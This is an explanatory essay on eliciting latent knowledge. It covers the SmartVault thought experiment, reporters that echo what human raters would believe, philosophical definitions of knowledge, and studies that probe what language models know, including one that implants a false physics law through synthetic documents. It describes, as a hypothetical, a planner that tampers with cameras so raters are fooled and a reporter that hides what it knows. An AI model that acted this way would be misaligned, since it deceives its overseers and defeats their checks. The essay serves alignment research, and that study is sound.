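# Does a neural network's latent knowledge have a principled definition, and what follows for eliciting it if not?

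## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to answer questions with what it knows, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot check. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem under this name and gave its standard example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published it, considered the problem central to alignment, and its announcement described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on getting language models to generalise to stronger oversight, still explains ELK in the terms used in 2021.

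The problem depends on what "knows" means. People readily say that someone knows something, whether or not they could define the word. But a neural network is a large collection of numerical weights adjusted by training, and it is not obvious what it would take for one to know that a diamond is missing. If "knows" has no principled meaning for a network, it is hard to say what a solution to ELK would have to achieve.

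### The SmartVault

The standard example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what the camera will show from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A planner then searches over many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good.

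The planner selects action sequences whose predicted video looks good, which doesn't guarantee that the diamond is safe. Some sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. In others, a thief takes the diamond after somebody has put a picture of it in front of the camera, and people watching the predicted video will rate those just as highly. More cameras would help for a while, but sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any number of them. Christiano and colleagues are unhappy in any case with a world in which people keep installing sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system. Sending a guard to look could also fail in the worst case, since the system might incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report.

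However, the predictor correctly predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after a long and complicated sequence of actions, and it could hardly have done so unless its computation somehow took the tampering into account. This is the intuition behind the claim that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. People also understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room, and they can ask whether this has happened without settling what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". If the owner could get a truthful answer, she could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

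### The reporter, and two ways it can turn out

Engineers add a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They cannot train it on the hard cases because nobody has reliable labels for them, so the obvious plan is to train it on easy ones. A weak AI runs the vault, any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough for people to spot, and people label what happened. The engineers hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly on these cases will keep doing so when the AI's plans become too sophisticated for people to follow.

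Whether it will do so depends on what the reporter has learned. Christiano and colleagues consider a simplified predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by conditional probabilities. They assume that people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. For example, the predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the owner has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A *direct translator* is a reporter that maps the predictor's variables onto the owner's. It finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of the owner's categories covers that point, so fake footage doesn't change its answer.

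A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. When the video would fool people, the human simulator gives the same wrong answer they would.

These two reporters behave identically on the training data. People could tell what happened in every training case, so a person's conclusion always matches the truth. Both reporters therefore get the same loss (the error score that training tries to minimise). If the labellers make even occasional mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes and so gets a lower loss. In a sense, the human simulator is the correct model of the training data, since human judgement produced the labels.

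### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues think it quite plausible that training will find the direct translator anyway, but they are looking for a *worst-case solution*, a training strategy that works however the predictor represents the world internally. They want this because a method that works for AI systems at roughly human level may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another.

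They pursue this standard through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible predictor for which it might fail. The builder then says what reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The breaker's scenario has to be coherent and physically possible, but it need not be likely. If the builder can show that the scenario makes no sense, or that training would find the good reporter, the breaker must try again. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

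In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then supply the labels. The operator knows which of a hundred camera vulnerabilities she exploited, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker gets answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more diligent onlooker who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

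The builder could instead penalise complicated reporters, hoping that translating a few concepts should be simpler than simulating a whole person. The breaker can respond with an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. A human simulator needs only people's rules of thumb about how objects behave, and the complexity of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the penalty can favour the human simulator.

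A subtler strategy favours reporters that answer from early steps in the predictor's computation, before it has predicted the footage. This can fail if a robber first disables the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, no human will believe the diamond is gone, though whether he will take it is not yet settled. A reporter trained this way can learn to stop at that point and answer that the diamond is safe.

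Even so, the three authors did not think the problem was hopeless. They report that Christiano would give perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and *knew* the answer was wrong. Scoring the game therefore requires some view about what a model knows.

### What counts as knowing

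Christiano and colleagues use the same word in their formal statement of the problem, in an appendix. They start with an ordinary model trained to minimise some loss. A solution is a modified model that can also take a question in natural language, and a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the old one and do about as well at the original task when it isn't asked a question. Most importantly, when asked a question Q, it must not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′.

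A model with no idea where the diamond is can satisfy this demand with any answer. The demand rules out only *clear failures*, in which the model gives a wrong answer although it unambiguously knows a better one. Applying it therefore requires deciding when a model counts as knowing a better answer, and the appendix offers seven informal criteria for this. Suppose that a thief has taken the diamond and left a screen in front of the camera, that the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond, and that the reporter answers "yes" when the owner asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

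1. The question is unambiguously about something out in the world, which the authors call Z, and it is equally clear in the relevant training examples. Here Z is whether the diamond is on the pedestal. A quick theft qualifies easily. If the thief had instead replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, people could reasonably disagree about what had been stolen and when.
2. The two answers are very different. "Yes" and "no" are. Two appraisals of the stone that differed by one percent would not be.
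3. Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them. A diamond on a pedestal normally shows up on camera. People need not understand everything else that could put a diamond in the picture.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about diamonds and thefts, hypothetical ones included, and it would answer the owner's question correctly wherever she could check, if that lowered its loss. This is meant to exclude cases where the model has simply misunderstood "diamond".
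5. Z matters to the model's task. The training process scores the predictor on footage, and an empty pedestal usually makes for different footage.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and the model achieves a lower loss *because* of that correlation. Some pattern of internal activity differs according to whether the diamond is there, and the forecasts are better for it. A pattern that merely happened to correlate, and played no part in forecasting, would not be enough.
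7. The same feature earns its keep on this particular input. The model's output has to score significantly better in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than in "some kind of counterfactual" where it is still there.

The last criterion is awkward to apply because the result depends on why the diamond stayed put. If the theft went wrong before the screen went up, the camera would record a scuffle, a forecast of a quiet room would score badly, and the criterion would be met. But if the thief put up a good enough screen and then left without the diamond, the footage would be the same as in the successful theft, the forecast would score just as well, and the criterion would not be met. The appendix leaves open which counterfactual is the right one. The owner would do better to ask whether there is a screen in front of the camera, since without one the footage of a successful theft would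 have ended on an empty pedestal.

Christiano and colleagues would probably not be much troubled by this, because they claim very little for the list. They say they have no formal definition of knowledge, they do not offer the criteria as necessary conditions, and they do not know how to test whether the criteria hold in an arbitrary case. The criteria also seem not to be sufficient, since they acknowledge that a breaker might construct a case that meets every criterion but in which the model, intuitively, still did not know. The builder would then have to argue the point. Christiano and colleagues do not expect a formal definition of the problem before someone solves it, and "until then, the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They also concede in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify what the direct translator's mapping should do, or even why such a mapping should exist.

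In *ELK Thought Dump*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski noted that nobody had defined knowledge. He found this understandable, since knowledge is notoriously hard to define, but he suspected that an actual solution might have to rely on a definition. When he later proposed some definitions, Christiano replied that a model knows the value of X only when it actually behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. Christiano added that this "definitely isn't well-defined", that it was the main way in which ELK itself is not well defined, and that he would love to fix it. In the meantime he thought it enough to work on cases where the model obviously knows, a defence that depends on there being enough such cases. He also thought the vagueness was a bigger problem for people trying to prove ELK impossible, since their arguments very often involve murky cases. His point may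 bear on *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which presents such a result, as its title indicates.

Sceptics doubt that latent knowledge has a principled definition. Some hold that knowledge comes in degrees, with no principled line between what a network knows and what someone could work out from its internal state with enough effort. Others hold that a network knows a fact only relative to a particular method of extracting it. The most radical treat knowledge as a useful fiction that helps predict what a system will do but corresponds to nothing inside the system that a reporter could report.

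## The argument from failed definitions

Philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge, and none of their definitions has won general acceptance. The simplest sceptical argument is that these failures are evidence that there is nothing to define. If so, engineers who want a reporter to state what the predictor "knows" are trying to elicit something that doesn't exist.

### What a definition would have to deliver

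A principled definition, in the sense ELK needs, would determine for any network, input and question whether the network knows the answer. It could not depend on human judgement of individual cases, as the seven criteria of Christiano and colleagues ultimately do. It also could not rest on an arbitrary choice. For example, if a network counted as knowing an answer whenever some simple procedure could read the answer off its internal state with 90% accuracy, the definition would need a reason for using 90% rather than 80%, and for using that procedure.

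Two simple definitions also give a verdict in every case, but neither is a useful test of a reporter. The first says that a network knows everything that anyone could work out from its internal state with unlimited effort. A network that stored the axioms of arithmetic would then know every theorem that follows from them, and hardly any reporter could meet that standard. The second says that a network knows only what it could not possibly be wrong about. It would then know next to nothing, and every reporter would pass.

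Someone who claims that knowledge has no principled definition could mean any of five things:

- Nobody has found the definition yet. People drank water for thousands of years before chemists worked out that it was H₂O.
- The word is vague. Some men are bald and some are not, but no particular number of hairs marks the boundary.
- The word is relative to something the speaker has left out. A passenger asleep on a train is still relative to her seat and moving relative to the track. Once someone names the reference point, the question has an answer.
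- The answer is indeterminate, because incompatible answers fit all the facts equally well. If a band splits in two and each half goes on touring under the old name, there may be nothing further to discover about which one is the original band.
- There is no fact at all. Sailors call the sea angry, and this is a useful warning, but nobody can be right or wrong about whether the sea is angry or merely annoyed.

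If latent knowledge has a definition that hasn't been found yet, that is an inconvenience for ELK, but researchers can work with a vague term if they stick to clear cases. If there is no fact about what a network knows, though, there is nothing for the reporter to report.

### Sixty years of counterexamples

On the textbook definition, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she is justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives a much older example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara. A thirsty traveller sees a mirage, believes there is water ahead, and finds water under a rock when she gets there. She has a good reason for her belief, but it is true only by luck.

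Philosophers responded by adding conditions. One was that the belief must not be inferred from anything false. But James might look across a park at a perfect robot dog and believe there is a dog in the field, while a real dog lies out of sight nearby. He formed his belief by looking, without inferring it from a falsehood. Robert Nozick required that the belief be *sensitive*, meaning that the person would not have held it if it had been false. In Saul Kripke's counterexample, a county is full of fake barns, all of them green, and has a single real barn, which is red. Henry drives past the real one and believes that he sees a red barn. His belief is sensitive because there are no red fakes, but he seems just as lucky as the traveller. His case is also a problem for definitions of knowledge as true belief from a reliable process, or as belief caused by the fact believed, because his eyesight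 is reliable and the real barn caused his belief.

In 1994 Linda Zagzebski in effect gave a recipe for such cases. For any extra condition that does not itself guarantee truth, one finds a justified belief that meets the condition but is false, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary sees her husband's brother in the living room, mistakes him for her husband, and falsely believes that her husband is in the room. If the story is changed so that her husband happens to be there too, her belief is true by luck.

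According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is still no consensus that anyone has solved the Gettier problem. The record of failure may be longer than people usually assume, since Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge back to British philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s. The sceptic argues by induction that knowledge probably has no definition, because able people have looked for one for a long time, every candidate has met counterexamples, and candidates designed for machines do no better.

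However, ELK may not inherit Gettier's problem. Every Gettier case involves someone who has a true belief but lacks something else that knowledge requires. The owner of the SmartVault doesn't need the predictor to have more than a true belief. If it represents the diamond as gone, and the diamond is gone, she wants to hear about it even if the predictor was right by luck. Some philosophers recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief, and ELK arguably needs only this sense. For example, someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want the number who would answer "Vienna".

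Epistemologists mostly assume that the people in their examples have beliefs, but whether a network has beliefs is disputed. Decades of argument about what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge are therefore weak evidence about whether a network's latent knowledge can be defined. The success or failure of definitions that could apply to machines matters more.

One candidate definition of knowledge comes from Fred Dretske, who wanted it to apply to frogs and dogs. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* starts from the idea that a signal carries information about a condition in the world when the signal's properties depend lawfully on that condition. Carrying information is clearly not enough for knowledge. The SmartVault's pedestal bends very slightly under the diamond's weight, so it carries information about whether the diamond is there, but nobody thinks the pedestal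 knows this. Dretske also requires an internal state whose content corresponds to the information that produced it. For a neural network, working out which internal state has which content is most of the problem. Other proposals limit the effort a decoder may spend extracting the information, or define knowledge through a causal model of the system.

### Five definitions and a platypus

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five definitions of knowledge from the philosophical literature for language models. They used some of them to test whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, knew that platypuses are mammals. They also surveyed philosophers and computer scientists, who rated an informal version of each definition on a five-point scale. The last two columns below give the shares who chose one of the top two ratings ("agree") or one of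 the bottom two ("disagree"), where the paper's text reports them.

| Definition, and the philosopher credited | A model knows a proposition if | Does Llama-3 know? | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | it is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | No | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
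| Justified true belief (Nozick) | it is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a partly interpretable justification | Yes | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | No verdict | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | it is true, the model is confident of it, and only truthfulness motivates that confidence | No verdict | 62% agree | 57% agree |
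| Successful prediction (Austin) | the model is probably right about it and about the relevant things that follow from it | Yes | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs. Together, the claims about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief definition. But it could correctly explain, step by step, why platypuses count as mammals, so it passes the justified version. It also passes the prediction version, which tolerates occasional errors, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

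This is a small demonstration, and Fierro and colleagues acknowledge that a real test would sample many more implied propositions. The contradiction also depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim without exceptions. In its step-by-step explanation, the model correctly described monotremes, the group that includes the platypus, as mammals that lay eggs. A schoolteacher might easily give the same answers, and people would still think she knew what a platypus was.

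The restatements are loose in places. Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to Nozick, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses him as the defender of sensitivity. They also turn Timothy Williamson's position into a definition, although he holds that knowledge cannot be analysed into anything simpler.

None of the five definitions meets the requirements for a principled one. Nobody who accepts the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem that follows from them, so under the strict true-belief definition nobody knows the axioms, and almost nothing counts as knowledge. If the "knowledge bank" is whatever the model outputs, the model knows everything it asserts, which makes the definition trivial. If it is a component inside the network, Fierro and colleagues are not aware of anyone who has found it. They consider it unsettled which kinds of justification are valid,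 and they have no agreed test for intellectual virtue in a language model. Under the prediction definition, someone has to choose which consequences are relevant and how reliable the model must be about them, for which they suggest a threshold such as 0.95.

The researchers recruited 105 respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts. About half were philosophers and a little over a third were computer scientists. With only about 38 computer scientists, one person's answer changes that group's result by more than two percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean very little. The researchers also did not explain in the questionnaire that the true-belief definition requires a model to believe everything that follows from what it believes, so many of the computer scientists who agreed with it may have been agreeing to something weaker.

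The two groups differed more clearly on whether language models know anything today. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while computer scientists split almost evenly (31% no, 34% yes). More people in both groups said that language models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

### From no definition to no fact

Even if the sceptic is right that no definition of knowledge will ever succeed, there may still be facts about who knows what. A counterexample works only because people agree about the case. Philosophers abandoned the textbook definition because nearly all of them judged that people like the traveller with the mirage did not know. The long record of successful counterexamples therefore shows that people often agree about who knows what without having a definition.

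Few interesting concepts have turned out to have a traditional analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing Jerry Fodor, so knowledge is not unusual if it lacks one. Biologists still disagree about how to define a species, and mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before anyone gave a satisfactory definition of a limit. Hannon points out in *Knowledge, Concept of* that "know" is one of the ten most common verbs in English and allegedly has an equivalent in every human language. People evidently manage to use the word without an agreed definition. In *Footnote to “Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?”*, McGinn holds that Gettier showed at most that one very demanding conception of analysis fails for knowledge.

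The track record also fits one of the milder possibilities fairly well, namely that "knows" is vague. If it is, any definition with a sharp boundary will put it in the wrong place for somebody, and counterexamples will keep coming. Several of the attempted repairs were themselves vague. Ernest Sosa proposed that a person knows something only if her belief would be true in all nearby possible situations in which she held it, but a defender of this condition still has to explain which situations count as nearby. Others required that the belief not be true merely by luck, and luck comes in degrees. Vagueness of this kind would not affect the clear cases, which are the ones Christiano and colleagues want to work on.

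The sceptic has a good reply, that the agreement concerns people. Everyone has a lifetime of practice in judging what other people know, but no comparable practice with networks. The survey suggests that even experts disagree on whether language models know anything, so a defender of ELK cannot assume that everyone will recognise a network's knowledge on sight. But the survey question was about language models in general, not a predictor that forecasts the results of camera tampering in detail, and people who disagree about the general question might still agree about such a predictor.

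### Training without a definition

The sceptic can also argue that engineers need a definition of knowledge even if speakers of English do not. Speakers who disagree about a hard case can talk it over, but engineers have to specify the loss before training begins. The sceptic concludes that if nobody can specify what knowledge is, nobody can train a reporter to report it.

But a training strategy need not contain the definition by which people judge it. Engineers train networks to recognise cats by supplying labelled photographs, without defining "cat". ELK strategies similarly train a reporter using labels about diamonds and thieves, and penalties for things like complexity or running time. People use the word "knows" only afterwards, when they ask whether the finished reporter commits any clear failures.

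This seems to answer the objection as far as training goes, but it is less satisfying about what happens afterwards. Engineers can test a cat recogniser on new photographs, but nobody can check a reporter's answers on the cases that matter most. Confidence in the reporter has to come from an argument that the strategy works, and making that argument requires specifying what "works" means. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry about researchers who try to read a network's beliefs directly from its internal workings. Unless these researchers can fully define the checks that pick out the correct interpretation, they cannot be confident that their methods will carry over to more powerful models.

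Even so, the argument may not need a full definition of knowledge. The breaker needs only one clear failure to refute a strategy, and the builder can show that a strategy works for every predictor by using only a necessary condition for knowing. For example, a predictor presumably cannot know that the diamond is gone unless its internal state carries enough information to settle the question. A reporter that answered correctly whenever that information was present would never commit a clear failure, whatever else knowledge requires.

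The seven criteria don't help the builder here, since they are not meant as necessary conditions. Meeting the information condition could take the reporter an astronomical amount of computation, depending on the form in which the information is present. A more practical condition would have to exclude such cases, which means deciding how much computation is too much.

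## Knowledge as a matter of degree

No obvious amount of computation separates a network that already knows an answer from one that could only work it out. The sceptic generalises from this, arguing that a network can know a fact to different degrees in several respects, and that there may be no principled way to say how much of each is enough to count as knowledge.

A model's knowledge can vary in at least four respects. The model can be more or less accurate, its answers may or may not stay the same when a question is reworded, it can use the information in many tasks or only in one, and it can be more or less confident. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four similar standards for deciding whether something inside a language model counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The paper allows that coherence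 and uniformity come in degrees.

Knowing something to some degree is different from having some degree of confidence in it. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance however the question is worded, and its advice fits that estimate. It is unsure whether it will rain, but it fully believes that rain is 60% likely. A second model answers "certainly" both when asked whether tomorrow will be wet and when asked whether it will be dry. It is confident both times, so averaging its answers to a 50% chance of rain describes neither answer.

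### Beliefs that are only partly there

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described states like the second model's in *In-Between Believing* (2001). It is not quite accurate to say either that a person in such a state believes something or that she doesn't. One of his examples is his own belief that a man who once lived across the hall from him was called Konstantin. Schwitzgebel knew the name then and expects to have forgotten it by the age of eighty. In between, he will remember it in some situations and not in others, and it would be odd if the belief disappeared at one particular moment.

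In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge is closed and tells his wife, but the next morning he absent-mindedly drives towards the bridge. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argues against Schwitzgebel's theory but writes that "there seems to be no clear answer" to the question of what Ben really believes.

On Schwitzgebel's theory, a belief is a bundle of dispositions. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed will tend to say so, plan another route, and be surprised to see traffic crossing it. Ben has some of these dispositions and lacks others. Once we know which ones he has, there is nothing more to discover about what he believes. In *How In Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015), Schwitzgebel compares half-believing to being partly extraverted, although he notes that something has usually gone wrong with a person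 who half-believes, which need not be true of someone who is partly extraverted.

He doubts that the main rival theories can handle such cases. Bayesians treat belief as a level of confidence, but 50% confidence that the bridge is closed doesn't describe Ben, who was sure it was closed when he spoke to his wife and drove as if he were sure it was open. Representationalists treat belief as something like a sentence stored in the mind, which is either there or not. They can reply that Ben had stored the sentence but failed to retrieve it.

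A language model might name the right band when asked which one played its first gig at a certain club, but the wrong band when the question is reworded. On Schwitzgebel's theory, the model has some of the dispositions that make up the belief, and it is a mistake to ask which answer shows what it really believes. His full theory, presented in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, also includes dispositions to have certain conscious experiences. Anyone who doubts that networks have experiences would have to leave these out or conclude that no network ever has more than part of a belief.

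Real models are often in such states, though rewording may not be the main reason. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it when given the passage it came from, and as *known* only if the model also answered each of four questions about it correctly in more than half of its attempts. Two questions followed the order of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played their first gig there?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, they still failed on 11–12%.

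Rewording the questions did not significantly change overall success rates in any of 104 comparisons, although it could still have changed the answers about particular facts. The direction of the question mattered more, since without reasoning first, GPT-5 could answer forward questions for 83% of the facts it encoded and reverse questions for 74%. In multiple choice, however, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models. A model that can pick Oasis from a list but cannot produce the name is much like Schwitzgebel with Konstantin.

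Researchers can also create these states on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a Llama model on invented documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than the true inverse square. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems. But when they showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model identified the law as false.

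### A score for how much a model knows

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of how well a model knows a fact. It uses the model to score a list of plausible answers to a question, then pairs every right answer with every wrong one. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. For example, three right answers (different ways of writing the same name) and four wrong ones make 12 pairs. If the right answer scores higher in 9 of them, K is 0.75. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5, and K = 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

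The scores can come from the model's outputs or from its internal state. Gekhman and colleagues used three output-based scores: the probability that the model produces the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a question and an answer. They say a model has *hidden knowledge* if K is clearly higher with the internal score than with any output-based score.

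They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct answer if it had not come up, and had another language model mark the answers right or wrong. They trained the probe on separate questions. It gave a higher K than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, K was 40% higher than with the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

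One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The list had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes 8 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2's raw probabilities ranked 3 of the pairs correctly, and its length-adjusted probabilities ranked 2. Asking the model to verify each answer ranked 5 correctly, and the probe ranked all 8.

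K is well defined once someone has chosen the list of answers and the way of scoring them, but its value depends on those choices. K gives every pair equal weight, and three of the four wrong answers about the bus are versions of "BMW". If only plain "BMW" is kept, the result for verification rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and that for raw probability falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The definition averages over every phrasing of a question, but the study used only one phrasing of each. Gekhman and colleagues also leave out related facts, such as whether a model that names Paris as the capital of France knows that Paris is in France.

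### Why degree alone is harmless, and weights are not

One version of the sceptical argument is that latent knowledge has no principled definition because knowledge comes in degrees. On this view, a principled definition must separate the networks that know a fact from those that don't, and any line between them would be arbitrary.

Knowledge could come in degrees and still have a principled definition. Temperature comes in degrees, and physicists define it exactly without saying at what point something becomes hot. A definition of knowledge could likewise give the degree to which a network knows something and let people choose their own thresholds. The owner of the SmartVault might ask for a report of everything the predictor knows to degree 0.9 or more, and lower that threshold if she bought a more valuable diamond, because she would have more to lose.

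But temperature is a single quantity, and knowledge seems to involve several. Suppose we test two models on the same fact. Model A answers correctly under 90% of rewordings but uses the fact in only half of the relevant tasks. Model B answers correctly under 60% of rewordings and uses the fact in 70% of the tasks.

| | Rewordings | Tasks | Score with equal weights | Score if tasks count three times as much |
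|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |

Model A knows the fact better if rewordings and tasks count equally, but Model B does if tasks count three times as much. If knowing the fact requires a score of at least two-thirds, only A knows it under the first weighting and only B under the second. Nothing about the models determines which weighting is right.

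This seems to me the strongest form of the argument from degrees.

 

Published papers already disagree in this way. Gekhman and colleagues credit a model with perfect knowledge of an answer it never produces if the probe ranks that answer first. By Calderon and colleagues' standard, a model that cannot produce the answer does not know it, whatever a probe finds. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the difference is probably not a misunderstanding. Slocum and colleagues found a similar split when they used a written instruction, rather than training, to convince a model of a falsehood. The model applied the falsehood in tasks such as writing code, but often gave it up when challenged. They concluded that the model did not genuinely believe the falsehood, and so gave more weight to whether it stuck to the falsehood when challenged than to whether it used it.

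Schwitzgebel's theory also leaves open how much weight each disposition gets. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, he writes that a person's dispositions must match the stereotype for an attitude "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". This is reasonable advice for describing Ben, since a speaker can list what Ben does, but it gives an engineer much less guidance.

A defender of ELK has two replies. The first is that many comparisons don't depend on how the criteria are weighted. People can argue about whether a marathon runner is fitter than a weightlifter, but both are fitter than someone who gets out of breath on the stairs. Similarly, a model that does better than another on every criterion knows the fact better under any weighting, and a model that scores 99% on every criterion knows the fact if anything does.

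The second reply is that a better theory might determine the weights, since the sceptic has shown only that nothing does so yet. Early thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between their fixed points, and nobody could say which was right until thermodynamics supplied a scale that did not depend on the liquid. But those thermometers already roughly agreed, which was good reason to think they measured one thing. Whether the different signs of knowledge also roughly agree is an empirical question.

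The evidence that a model's consistency tracks its accuracy is mixed. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before a question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and measured how much the model's answers changed. On arithmetic problems, correct answers were more consistent than incorrect ones about 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models. On school statistics questions the figure was 60%, where chance would give 50%.

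Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found closer agreement among capable models. They could use a single number to predict well how these models responded to 16 differently worded requests about the same case, and adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. But the number represents confidence about a yes-or-no question, so the result does not show that knowledge as a whole is a single quantity.

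### Whether capable models leave fewer doubtful cases

In the discussion around ARC's prize for ELK proposals, ARC researchers accepted that it is always very subtle to say what a model knows. They thought this was harder for weak models. A more capable model definitely knows many more things, so it is easier to notice when a reporter has definitely failed to report one of them. They also thought that the cases in which an AI kills people seem to involve this kind of definite knowledge. They therefore preferred to build their counterexamples around very capable models, although they thought the spirit of the problem applied to tiny ones as well. One of them held that a linear regression has no latent knowledge, but that even a two-layer network solving many related problems has some.

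This reply doesn't depend on solving the weighting problem, because a model that improves in every respect will count as knowing more under any reasonable weighting. Results from Calderon and colleagues partly support the reply. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model failed to encode fell from 85% for the smallest to 23% for the largest, and it is close to zero for the best models from Google and OpenAI. Wu and colleagues also found that newer models gave more consistent answers, but they report this trend for the school statistics questions, where consistency did little to predict whether an answer was right.

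However, doubtful cases can increase along with clear ones. Larger Gemma models more often encoded facts that they could not recall. This isn't a problem for the breaker, who can choose her example. But the owner of the SmartVault cannot choose what thieves will do, so she would like to know what proportion of her questions have clear answers.

Most of these measurements also rely on models that answer questions, but the SmartVault predictor only forecasts footage. Engineers could check whether it forecasts the results of tampering accurately under different lighting or from different camera angles, but they could not test it with reworded questions. To test how firmly it knows that the diamond is gone, they would first need a decoder, and a bad decoder could make the predictor seem to lack knowledge it has.

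## Knowledge as relative to whoever reads the network

A decoder that is too powerful causes the opposite problem, because it can make a network seem to know things that the decoder computed itself. We could avoid depending on decoders by returning to the definition that a network knows whatever its internal state determines, whether or not anyone can read it off, but that definition is far too weak.

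Abram Demski gives the example of a book about SuperSort, an imaginary sorting algorithm that is faster than any real one. If someone asks the book's owner to speed up a program, she can look the algorithm up, so in a practical sense she knows how to do it. If the book is encrypted and she has no key, she can't look it up. The encrypted pages still determine the text completely, because someone with unlimited time could try every key until the pages became readable. Trying every 128-bit key would take about ten trillion years on a computer that tests a billion billion keys per second.

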